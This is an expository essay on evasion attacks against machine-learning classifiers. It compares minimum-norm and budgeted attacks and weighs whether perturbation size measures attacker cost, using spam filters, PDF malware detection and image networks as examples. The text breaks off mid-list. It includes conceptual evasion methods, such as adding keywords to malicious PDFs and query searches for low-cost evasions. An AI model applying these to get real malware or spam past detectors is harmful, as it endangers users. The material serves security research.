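# Minimum-norm perturbations as a model of attacker cost, from Biggio et al. (2013) onward

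## Background: evasion attacks and the size of a change

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, spammers misspell tell-tale words to get past a mail filter, and malware writers pad a file with harmless code until a detector lets it through. Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike poisoning, which tampers with the data the classifier learns from. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks as well, and evasion has since become a large field of research, much of it about images.

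Most of that research allows the attacker to make only small changes to an input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe this as the usual restriction on the attacker in work on defences. Researchers must then choose how to measure the size of a change and justify that choice. Some have argued that because changing an input costs the attacker something, the distance between the altered input and the original can represent the cost of the attack. Evaluating that argument requires a few definitions, which a spam filter can illustrate.

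### A spam filter as a decision function

A classifier works on numbers, so the first step is to convert the email into numbers called features. Together they place the email at a point in feature space. In the simplest text filter, each feature is 1 if a particular word appears in the message and 0 if it does not. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, built such a filter from a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. They compiled a dictionary from the first 5,000 messages and kept the 200 terms that best separated spam from legitimate email.

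Training then gives each feature a weight. A linear classifier multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

This g is the decision function. The classifier labels an input "malicious" when g is at least 0 and "legitimate" otherwise. The points where g is 0 form the decision boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more. A neural network computes its score in a far more complicated way and its boundary curves, but with two classes it still chooses the label by comparing a score with a threshold.

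An attacker evades the filter by pushing g below 0. Suppose a message scores 1.5, the word "prize" has a weight of 1.2, and "agenda" has a weight of −0.6. Misspelling "prize" lowers the score by 1.2, and adding "agenda" lowers it by another 0.6, so the message passes with a score of −0.3. Real spammers use both tricks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount that early attacks on linear filters changed the words with the largest absolute weights first, which kept the number of altered words down and the message readable.

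The original message is the attacker's starting point, x. The altered message is x + δ, and the difference δ is the perturbation.

### Four measures of size

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. Four norms are in common use, and *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) describes the kind of change each one favours.

- **L0** is the number of features changed. Altering one feature beyond recognition is a small change, and a slight touch to every feature is a large one. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count where it was.)
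- **L1** is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …. A small change stays in a few features and also keeps the total amount down.
- **L2** is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Squaring penalises any single big change, so a small perturbation tends to be a little here and a little there.
- **L-infinity** is the largest change to any one feature. Every feature may move at once, provided that none moves far.

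The choice of norm can determine which of two changes is smaller. For example, a handwritten digit might be stored as 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 784 in L0, 7.84 in L1, 0.28 in L2 and 0.01 in L-infinity. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a perturbation of size 1 in all four norms. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller in L0 and L1, but larger in L2 and L-infinity.

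Demontis and colleagues choose the norm to suit the kind of data being attacked. They use L1 for spam because a spammer usually wants to alter as few words as possible, which makes the attack sparse. They use L2 for images because an attacker may prefer to blur the whole image slightly rather than ruin scattered pixels, which makes the attack dense.

Most of these differences disappear in a filter that records only whether a word is present. Each feature that changes does so by exactly 1, so L1 equals L0, L2 is the square root of L0, and L-infinity is 1 for any alteration. L0, L1 and L2 can rank alterations differently only when features can take many values, as pixels and word counts do.

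### The smallest change and the most harmful one

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats evasion as a problem with two objectives, increasing the classifier's error and keeping the perturbation small. These conflict because driving the classifier further into error takes a larger perturbation. Attack designers usually optimise either objective and turn the other into a constraint.

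A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) < 0

A maximum-confidence attack starts from a budget, written d_max or, in most work on images, ε. The attacker uses the budget to push the input as far as possible into the wrong class:

minimise g(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ d_max

A minimum-norm attack solves for the size of the perturbation, whereas a maximum-confidence attack works within a limit chosen beforehand. The attacker in the second case gains nothing by staying below the limit.

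According to NIST, Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", minimised the L2 norm of the perturbation, whereas Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, minimised the decision function, with a cap on the distance. People confuse these two problems, even in print. Kantchelian and colleagues, for example, write down the minimum-norm problem but say that they are following the definition in the 2013 paper. The error does not affect their algorithm, but it matters when modelling what an attacker wants, because a spammer who would like to change as little as possible has a different goal from one who will change anything up to a limit.

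### A filter with two features

A filter with two features illustrates this with numbers. Let w = (3, 4), and let the starting point x have g(x) = 10, so it is labeled "malicious". The attacker can freely raise or lower both features, which are real numbers. (Real attackers have less freedom: a pixel has a maximum brightness, and a keyword in a PDF file may be easy to add but impossible to remove without breaking the file.) The value of b and the exact position of x don't affect what follows.

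The attacker has to bring g down by 10, and a perturbation δ changes g by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. How far the input must move depends on the norm, and for a linear classifier the answer is exact. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that

least change in Lp = |g(x)| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The quantity ‖w‖q is the dual norm of the weights. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. For the example this gives

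- in L1, 10 / max(3, 4) = 10/4 = 2.5
- in L2, 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 10/5 = 2
- in L-infinity, 10 / (3 + 4) = 10/7, or about 1.43.

Moving the input by these distances puts it exactly on the boundary, where g = 0 and the label is still "malicious". Any further step in the same direction evades the classifier.

We can see why the dual norm appears by growing a shape around the starting point until it touches the boundary, as Franceschi and colleagues do in their proof. For L-infinity the shape is a square, and a corner touches first. Both features have then moved by the full distance, so each unit of distance lowers g by 3 + 4 = 7. For L1 the shape is a diamond with its corners on the axes. A corner again touches first, but here only one feature moves, the one that lowers g by 4 per unit. For L2 the shape is a circle, which touches the boundary at the foot of the perpendicular from the starting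 point, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) also note in *DeepFool*.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) takes a lemma from Melachrinoudis that gives both the perturbation and its length. The table shows the three perturbations, each measured in all four ways.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, −2.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
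| L2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | (−1.43, −1.43) | 2 | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 |

The figures 2.5, 2 and 1.43 are on different scales, so they don't show that the L-infinity attack is the easiest. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The L-infinity solution would exceed the minimum by about 14% if the attacker's true cost were the L1 distance, and the L1 solution would exceed it by 75% if the true cost were the L-infinity distance. The formula doesn't cover L0, but it isn't needed here because changing either feature alone is enough, by 2.5 for the second or 3.33 for the first. L0 treats these two changes as equal.

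The gaps between the norms widen with more features. If each of 784 pixels has a weight of 1 and g is still 10, the smallest change needed is 10 in L1, about 0.36 in L2 and about 0.013 in L-infinity. Many tiny changes in the right direction add up, so an image can cross the boundary without any one pixel changing visibly.

The norm also affects what a defender should do. Since the least L1 change is g divided by the largest weight, a filter resists sparse attacks better if no single weight is large. Demontis and colleagues confirmed this on spam and PDF malware. Of the linear classifiers they compared, the one whose training penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more words or keywords.

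If the attacker instead has a perturbation limit of d_max = 3 in L2, a maximum-confidence attack lowers g by 3 × 5 = 15, to −5, with the perturbation (−1.8, −2.4). With d_max = 1, it lowers g only to 5, and the message stays blocked. Because the classifier is linear, this attack has the same direction as the minimum-norm attack and differs only in where it stops. If the boundary is curved, the directions can differ too.

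For any one input, a budget is enough to evade the classifier if and only if it exceeds the least change. Researchers use this to describe a whole classifier. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation up to a stated budget. Suppose the two-feature filter receives four spam messages, with g equal to 2, 10, 20 and 30. Their least L2 changes are 0.4, 2, 4 and 6, so robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 1, 50% at 3, 25% at 5 and zero just beyond 6. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve. Others prefer a single figure, such as the median least change, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

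Most nonlinear classifiers have no such formula, so researchers use algorithms to search for the smallest change. If the search misses the smallest perturbation, it overestimates the distance and makes the model look more robust than it is.

These calculations describe the classifier and the input, but not why a spammer should care whether a perturbation has size 2 or size 20. The literature gives several reasons. The first is cost. Changes take effort or money, and Kantchelian and colleagues write that distance "can be used to model the cost" to the attacker. The second is concealment, since a person who looks at the altered input might notice a large change and act on it. The third is preserving content, because a spam message too obfuscated to read can't sell anything. The size may also be a test of the model, in which the attacker is only a device for finding the worst case. Carlini and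 colleagues would want it measured for this purpose even if no real attacker existed.

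## The case for distance as the attacker's cost

A spammer has written the message she expects to sell the most. The filter blocks it, so she has to change it, and each change takes more work or makes the message sell less. She will therefore change as little as she can, or at least no more than still leaves the message worth sending. If the size of a change tracks how much the spammer loses by making it, a defender can measure that size to learn how much she loses by evading the filter.

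This argument is older than the research on adversarial images. It comes from work on spam filters, where researchers first assigned costs to changes and then derived distances from those costs.

### A price for every change

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treat spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing a feature from one value to another has a cost for the adversary, and leaving it unchanged has none. The cost of turning message x into message x′, written W(x, x′), is the sum of these feature costs. The adversary gains utility when spam gets through and loses utility when the filter catches it. The difference, ΔU, is the value of a successful disguise.

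Their filter is naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A word counts towards spam by the logarithm of how much likelier it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks a message when the total exceeds a threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call the excess the gap. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes it:

minimise W(x, x′) subject to (fall in the total) ≥ gap(x)

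She then compares the cost with ΔU and uses the disguise only if it costs less than it earns.

Suppose a message's score exceeds the filter's threshold by 3. Misspelling "prize" would lower the score by 2 at a cost of 1, adding "agenda" would lower it by 1.5 at a cost of 0.5, and removing the link to the shop would lower it by 4 at a cost of 6. The lowest-cost way past the filter is to misspell "prize" and add "agenda", for a total cost of 1.5. A spammer who gains 5 from getting through will make both changes, but one who gains only 1 will send the message unchanged and let the filter block it.

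With thousands of words the search becomes hard, because it includes the knapsack problem, which has no known fast solution. Dalvi and colleagues round the word scores to whole numbers, find the lowest-cost way to close each smaller gap with fewer features, and use those results to find a way to close the real gap. The answer is approximate, but the adversary can make it as precise as they like by rounding more finely.

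They call this answer the minimum cost camouflage and define it as the nearest message "costwise" that the filter lets through. Distance here is cost by definition, so there is no need to show that the two correspond. Raising a feature may cost more than lowering it, and a large change may cost no more than a small one. The main restriction is that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. Two misspellings that together make a sentence unreadable therefore cost the same as they would in separate sentences.

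The weakness of this model is that someone has to specify the costs. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows all of the other's costs and gains. They concede that this is unlikely in practice and suggest that each side could make a rough guess.

### The cheapest message that gets through

Dalvi and colleagues also let the adversary know the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only send test messages and see which ones pass. Their attacker has a cost function a(x), which gives every possible message a cost of zero or more. They define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message that the classifier passes:

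MAC = min a(x) over all x that the classifier labels "legitimate"

For the cost function they propose a weighted sum of changes,

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + …

where xᵃ is the message that the attacker would most like to send. For a spammer this is the email with the best sales pitch. The weight aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would presumably hurt sales more than removing most other words, so its weight should be larger.

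If every weight is 1, this formula is a standard norm, the L1 distance, and equal changes to any feature cost the attacker the same. Lowd and Meek suggest that it could describe a spammer who wants to add or obscure as few words as possible. A more practical reason they give for using it is that equal weights make some of the attacker's search problems solvable.

For a linear classifier with continuous features, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost per unit. The two-feature filter from the previous section has weights of 3 and 4 and a starting score of 10. If both features cost 1 per unit, the attacker changes the second feature by 2.5. If the second feature costs 2 per unit, that change costs 5, whereas changing the first feature by 3.33 costs 3.33. An attacker who minimized plain L1 distance would still change the second feature,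 at a cost 50% higher than necessary.

When features only record whether a word is present, the search is harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word matters to the filter can be computationally intractable. But they give a method that works when every word change counts equally. The attacker starts from a message that passes the filter and lists the words in which it differs from her ideal message. She tries undoing each difference, or replacing two differences with one, and keeps any change that leaves the message still passing. When no such change remains, her message differs from the ideal in at most twice as many words as necessary, and she has not had to learn the filter's weights.

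In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the search beyond linear filters to any classifier for which either the blocked inputs or the passed inputs form a convex region (one with no dents or holes). They kept the weighted L1 cost because attackers usually care more about some features than others, such as the URL that a spam message exists to deliver. Their longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), adds other norms and two extreme weights. An infinite weight means that the attacker must leave the feature unchanged, and a weight of zero means that she doesn't care how it changes.

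Their attacker accepts any evasion whose cost is within a chosen factor of the minimum. The following search applies when the blocked region is convex.

1. Start with a cost known to be too low and a cost known to be enough.
2. Pick a cost between them and spend all of it on one feature, trying each feature in turn, upwards and downwards.
3. If one of these messages passes, that cost is enough. If the filter blocks them all, it is too low.
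4. Repeat with the narrower range.

Step 3 works because the messages in step 2 are the corners of the L1 diamond. If the filter blocks every corner and the blocked region is convex, it blocks everything inside the diamond.

With 200 features there are 400 corners. If the attacker knows that the answer lies between 1 and 1,024 and wants to come within a factor of 2, she needs four rounds, or at most 1,600 test messages. For L2 the corresponding shape is a ball, which has no corners, and the attacker would have to test it from a vast number of directions. Nelson and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of queries, which for these figures comes to (4/3)⁹⁹, or more than two trillion in the worst case. (Some convex regions are easier than others, and a linear filter is easy in either norm.)

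The cost assigned to each feature therefore affects how hard a low-cost evasion is to find, as well as how much it costs. A feature with infinite cost drops out of the search, while one with zero cost breaks the guarantee, because the attacker can move any distance along it and a message that passes could be arbitrarily far away.

Nelson and colleagues don't expect real attackers to find this easy. An attacker may get unreliable answers from the filter or know only some of its features. She also has to send real emails, and working out which email corresponds to a given set of feature values is often difficult. These difficulties take time and effort, which the cost function leaves out because it depends only on the finished message.

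### An attacker with a budget

Biggio and colleagues, including Blaine Nelson, drew on all this work. They wanted an attack that would also work on classifiers with curved boundaries, such as neural networks. They describe the attacker by her goal, knowledge and capability.

The attacker wants a malicious input to pass as legitimate, which only requires the score g to fall just below zero. But a defender could stop such an attack by moving the threshold slightly, so Biggio et al. (2013) assume that the attacker wants the score as low as possible. Biggio and Roli later turned this point into a general objection to minimal perturbations.

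An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier and the labels it gives to test inputs. Biggio and colleagues study an attacker with perfect knowledge, who knows the trained classifier, and one with limited knowledge, who knows only the features and the type of classifier. The attacker with limited knowledge collects her own data, trains a substitute classifier and attacks the substitute.

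Biggio and colleagues use distance to limit the attacker's capability. The attacker cannot change the training data, but she can turn her own input x⁰ into any x for which d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. Minimising g within that limit is the maximum-confidence problem from the previous section, with a general distance d in place of a norm. They leave the choice of d to the application but say that it "should reflect the adversary's effort required to manipulate samples" or the cost of doing so. Their example is a spammer who can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning. They vary d_max instead of estimating it, to show how the classifier performs as attackers gain more freedom.

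An attacker with this kind of budget gains nothing by staying further below the limit. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, by contrast, the attacker's costs reduce her payoff, so a disguise that costs 2 is better for her than one that costs 3.

Both attackers nevertheless succeed on the same inputs, because a budget is enough exactly when it exceeds the input's minimal adversarial cost. If the attack always finds the best change, we can therefore read a robustness curve as a distribution of minimal costs, even though the attack that produced it was not designed to minimise cost. This is the best defence of interpreting Biggio and colleagues' experiments in terms of cost.

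### How the attack works

Biggio and colleagues use gradient descent to search for the best change when the boundary is curved. The gradient of g points where the score rises fastest, so the attack moves in the opposite direction.

1. Begin at the original malicious input.
2. Take a small step of fixed length against the gradient.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from the original, move it back to the edge of the permitted region. This is called projection.
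4. Stop when further steps no longer improve the result.

Some features, such as word counts, can only take whole-number values. For these, the attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the permitted change that best matches the gradient, provided the change actually lowers the score.

This procedure can get stuck. The classifier learned its score from training data, and in regions with little data the score may vary almost arbitrarily. An attack can enter such a region and stop where g is flat but still positive. If the attacker is working from a substitute classifier, the substitute may also approximate the real classifier poorly where neither had much data.

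Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term that draws the attack towards legitimate inputs:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here ĝ is the score, or the substitute's estimate of it. The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ, and k is a function that is largest when x is close to xᵢ and decreases with distance at a rate set by h. A point surrounded by legitimate examples is therefore better for the attacker than an isolated one. The weight λ sets how much the sum counts. Biggio et al. call this term mimicry, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

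Mimicry moves the input along a less direct route, so it may require more changes to reach the same score, but the attack is less likely to get stuck. Biggio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the probability of evasion and the number of changes. If changes cost money, the attacker pays extra for reliability, which a minimum-norm attacker would not do.

Biggio et al. (2013) illustrate the attack by altering a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier mistakes it for a 7. The total change is limited to 5,000 grey levels. Since each pixel ranges from 0 to 255, this is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. The attack runs for 500 steps of 10 grey levels each, continuing past the decision boundary until it reaches the limit. Without mimicry, the final image looks little like a 7, although the classifier labels it as one. With mimicry, the score falls more slowly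 and the image becomes a blend of a 3 and a 7.

### The PDF experiment

Attackers have nothing to gain from disguising a handwritten 3, and Biggio and colleagues call this a toy example. Their main experiment uses malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects such as pages, scripts and embedded media, and keywords give each object's type. The classifier counts how often each of about 100 keywords appears.

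The attack may raise keyword counts but never lower them. Adding keywords is easy because the format lets a user append a new version to an existing document. The distance is L1, which here is the number of keywords added.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 benign files from the web. They split the files at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits. They varied the attacker's budget, d_max, from 0 to 50 and recorded the false negative rate, the share of malicious files the classifier missed. At every budget they held the false positive rate, the share of benign files wrongly flagged, at 0.5%, because a classifier could otherwise look secure by flagging nearly everything.

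The first classifiers were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which place a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded them by adding 5 to 10 keywords, regardless of how strictly the SVM was set to fit its training data. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack keeps adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword's count reaches a cap of 100, and then moves on to the next. Ten additions may well be ten copies of one keyword. In most cases the attack began with /Linearized, which marks a file laid out for quick loading over the web.

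SVMs with curved boundaries resisted the attack better. Neural networks appeared more resistant still because their score was nearly flat around many of the malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack made little progress. When Biggio and colleagues added mimicry, the attack evaded the neural networks far more often. It also did better against the curved SVMs when the attacker had perfect knowledge. It did worse against linear SVMs, because following the gradient alone already worked and mimicry only used up additions.

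The first attack on the neural networks missed smaller perturbations that would have evaded them, so the networks looked more robust than they were. A different attack at the same perturbation budgets showed that the first curve had overstated the distance needed for evasion.

Limiting the attacker's knowledge barely protected the classifiers. Biggio and colleagues trained substitute classifiers on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real classifier was trained on, and labelled those files by querying the real classifier. Without mimicry, attacks designed on the substitutes succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. A skilled attacker therefore needs little data, but she still has to collect it and train a model, and d includes none of that work.

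### Why a change should cost anything

Biggio et al. (2013) say little about why changes are costly beyond the remark about spam losing its meaning. In a book chapter a year later, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, the same group (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) writes that the distance should account for whatever limits the impact of the attack, and gives two examples.

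For spam, researchers usually count the altered words because they assume that a heavily altered message conveys its offer less well. For PDF malware, adding content makes the file larger, so it takes longer to transmit and infects fewer machines.

In both examples, the attacker loses income but has no added expenses. The argument can still apply, because Lowd and Meek had already defined their cost function to include either a higher cost or a lower utility. A dollar of lost sales is as bad as a dollar of expenses to someone deciding whether to attack.

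The chapter also describes a case in which evasion took real resources. In 2006 spammers began putting their text into images, which text filters could not read. Developers added text extraction to the filters, spammers added noise to the images to block it, and researchers then trained classifiers on visual features. Image spam later declined. Biggio and colleagues think the filters may have contributed, but they note that images also took more time to generate and more bandwidth to send, so spammers could not send as many. Imitating legitimate images would have required more colours and elements, and so even larger files.

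This is the most persuasive form of the argument. A spammer sends the same altered message to many people, so a small increase in its size adds up to a real expense, and evading the next filter would have increased the size again. But the chapter calls the cause of the decline debatable and gives no figures for what the images cost. It also doesn't measure how fast sales fall as words change or infections fall as files grow. The chapter makes it plausible that changes cost the attacker something, but it doesn't establish how much or whether the cost is proportional to the size of the change.

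These reasons fit a minimum-norm attacker better than the one in the experiments. A spammer who loses sales with every altered word should stop altering the message once it gets past the filter. The chapter mentions such an attacker, who wants to get as much spam as possible past the filter while changing it as little as possible. But for its own attack on SVMs, it keeps the 2013 attacker, who uses the whole budget, because that attacker represents the worst case for the classifier.

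Kantchelian and colleagues apply the cost argument directly to minimum-norm attacks, describing spammers who look for "small, cost-effective changes". They assume that the cost can be broken down by feature, and their method can give each feature its own cost when the distance is L0. In their experiments, though, every pixel has the same cost.

### When distance can stand for cost

The argument needs several things to be true, and some are easier to grant than others.

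Distance must be measured from the input that the attacker would use if there were no classifier, because only then does every change move her away from what she wants. Lowd and Meek call it reasonable to assume that the messages most similar to the ideal one are the best, and for a spammer with a carefully written advertisement it probably is. The assumption is less reasonable if she could write ten quite different advertisements that sell equally well, because the distance from one of them would then be a poor measure of her losses.

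The features also have to correspond to things the attacker does. Biggio and colleagues note that adding content to a PDF can change several features at once. If inserting one page raises three keyword counts by one each, the distance is 3 even though the attacker has done one thing. Distance can also understate the attacker's effort, since a change that takes hours may barely change the features.

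The norm must also reflect how costs accumulate. Under L0, each changed feature costs the same, however large the change. Under L1, cost is proportional to the total amount of change. Both are easy to imagine as real costs, such as a fixed amount per word or per kilobyte. Under L2, the same total change costs less when it is spread over more features. Changing four features by one unit each costs 2, whereas changing one feature by four units costs 4. Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so an attacker who alters one feature by 0.1 can alter every other feature by 0.1 at no extra cost. It is hard to think of a real expense that works this way, so L-infinity needs a special justification as a model of cost, though it may have other merits.

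An experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues shows that the choice of distance can determine whether a defence appears to raise or lower the attacker's cost. They trained an ensemble of decision trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Over 1,000 rounds of training, they added more than 11 million images, each altered in up to 28 pixels to fool the current model. Measured by L0, the number of pixels changed, the final model was harder to evade than any of the seven other models they tested, at least for the best attacks their solver found in an hour. Measured by L1 (the total change in brightness), L2 or L-infinity, it was easier to evade than the same kind of ensemble without the extra training.

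How closely distance must match cost depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the aim is to find the cheapest evasion for a given input, cost only has to increase with distance. The nearest evasion is then also the cheapest, even if the tenth change costs a hundred times as much as the first. The same condition is enough to compare two classifiers if one lets fewer inputs through at every budget and cost depends on distance in the same way for all inputs.

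We can say that a defence has doubled the attacker's costs only if cost is proportional to distance. If the first change accounts for most of the cost, going from 5 changes to 10 adds very little. To say that a defence will make an attacker give up, we need to know the price of a change and the gain from success. Dalvi and colleagues build their model around comparing these two quantities, W and ΔU, but a curve with d_max on its horizontal axis shows neither. Biggio and colleagues use their curves to compare classifiers, and the weakest condition is usually enough for that.

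### The keyword count as a price list

The PDF experiment satisfies some of these conditions. The starting point is a working malicious file, which is surely what the attacker would like to send. The ban on removing keywords is realistic as well, and amounts to an infinite price on every removal. (The weights of Nelson and colleagues could not express this, since they charge the same for raising a feature as for lowering it. The prices of Dalvi and colleagues could.)

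The distance is a less convincing measure of the attacker's cost for additions. It counts every added keyword as 1. Biggio and colleagues list the keywords that their attack added most often and explain how an attacker would add some of them. She would insert a comment for /Comment, embed some legitimate code for /OpenAction, and add new pages for /PageLayout. These are different tasks, and they add different amounts of data to the file. If the harm to the attacker comes from larger files, as the 2014 chapter claims, then the natural distance would be the number of bytes added, which would differ between a comment and a page.

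Giving each keyword a weight easily corrects for unequal costs, but the overall level of those costs is a bigger problem. Biggio and colleagues describe inserting new objects as "rather easy" and say that the attacker can "simply" insert comments. An attacker who has written a program to add one comment can presumably use it to add fifty. The files would grow, but the experiment recorded evasion rates, not file sizes or infections, so it doesn't show that the growth would have cost the attacker anything noticeable. Their description suggests that the cost of an addition may be close to zero, and if it is zero, distance doesn't limit the attacker at all.

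Counting every keyword equally is defensible because Biggio and colleagues had no data on what each one costs the attacker, and equal costs are a natural default without such data. They also said that the right distance depends on the application, and their algorithm would work just as well with another one. Someone who knew the true costs could use them and redraw the curves.

The main finding also holds if adding keywords takes almost no effort. If 5 to 10 keywords are enough to evade a linear SVM, then easy additions make it even less secure than the count suggests. But they undermine findings that a classifier is secure. Biggio and colleagues conclude that SVMs with curved boundaries provide "a higher degree of security" than linear ones because they withstand more additions. This holds for an attacker who minds making more additions. If the attacker doesn't mind, the budget of 50 is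 arbitrary, and security depends on whether any number of additions would get the file through.

The spam filter is a better example for the cost argument than the malicious PDF, because a customer has to read the altered words and still want to buy the product. The PDF can infect a machine without anyone reading its keywords.

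## The case for the smallest change as a measure of the model

If adding a keyword to a PDF takes no effort, the number of added keywords can't measure attacker cost. The smallest number that changes the classifier's output is still a property of the classifier. Some researchers use minimum-norm perturbations only to measure how far an input can move before the model's output changes, not to estimate attacker cost.

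### A test of smoothness

This view goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013). Researchers had assumed that a network which labels a photograph x correctly also labels its near-copies correctly, meaning every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε for some small radius ε. The assumption is reasonable, because a change too small to see doesn't turn a picture of a car into one of an ostrich.

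Szegedy and colleagues tested it by looking for the nearest exception:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the network's label for image x, and l is a wrong label that they choose in advance. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimise a weighted sum, c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). The loss is small when the network assigns the label l, and c sets the weight on the size of the change. They search over c for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation and the true least distance may be smaller.

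For every image they tried, they found a small change that made the network misclassify it. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they measured the root-mean-square change per pixel, with black to white counting as 1. An average change of 0.058, or an L2 distance of about 1.6, reduced a small network's accuracy on its training digits from 100% to zero. Random noise did far less damage. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right with noise of standard deviation 1, which left them hardly readable.

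A large least distance does not by itself make a good classifier. The model that needed the largest change, 0.14, was a linear one with a very heavy penalty on its weights, and it got 20% of the test digits wrong. The small network got 1.6% wrong. (A model that gave every image the same label would have an infinite least distance.)

Some of the exceptions also fooled a separately trained network, so they were not accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Perturbations made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, but this rose to 43% when they were stretched to a size of 0.1. Noise of that size caused errors on fewer than 3% of the digits.

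They also studied sensitivity without running any attack, by calculating an upper limit on how much each layer of a network can magnify the difference between two inputs. For AlexNet, a well-known image network, the limits for the eight layers with weights multiply to nearly 800,000. Small limits would have guaranteed that no exception lies nearby, but with limits this large, there may or may not be one.

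None of this involves attacker cost. Szegedy and colleagues suggest, for example, using the altered images as extra training data to make the network more accurate on ordinary images.

### A ball of known labels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason to measure a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel, the L-infinity norm. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than that, the camera or file format could not have recorded the difference, so it should not affect the classifier's output. The L-infinity norm makes little sense as a measure of attacker cost, but it suits this argument because rounding can change every pixel at once, each only slightly.

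Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error:

δ = ε · sign(∇J)

where J is the error that training tries to reduce. This attack spends its whole budget, as the attack of Biggio and colleagues does, and does not look for the smallest change. But the two budgets have different purposes. Biggio et al. (2013) wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort. Goodfellow and colleagues use the budget to mark out images whose correct label they already know.

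They need such a region because they can't count an output as an error without knowing the right answer. A person could label every altered image, but that would be far too slow for training. Goodfellow and colleagues compare their method to replacing the person with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". If the original image is a 3, every image within ε of it is also labeled a 3.

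Copying the label fails if the ball is big enough to contain images that really belong to another class. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25, about 64 times the precision of an 8-bit pixel, so sensor precision can't justify it. They argue instead that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. This is convincing for handwritten digits, but it relies on human readers, and someone would have to make the argument again for every new kind of data.

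At this budget, a standard network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of the same kind on clean and altered digits with equal weight, and its error on altered digits fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped against the attack. Training on both clean and altered digits also reduced error on ordinary digits, which is useful even if nobody attacks the network. That error averaged 0.78%, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size trained only on clean digits.

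### How one algorithm finds the smallest change

Later researchers wanted more reliable ways to find the least distance. In 2021, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, by Pintor, Roli and colleagues, presented FMN, an attack that works with all four common norms. It uses a quantity L, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. L is negative when the model misclassifies the input.

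The attack starts with no perturbation and a budget ε of zero, and then repeats these steps.

1. Calculate L and its gradient at the current point.
2. Adjust the budget.
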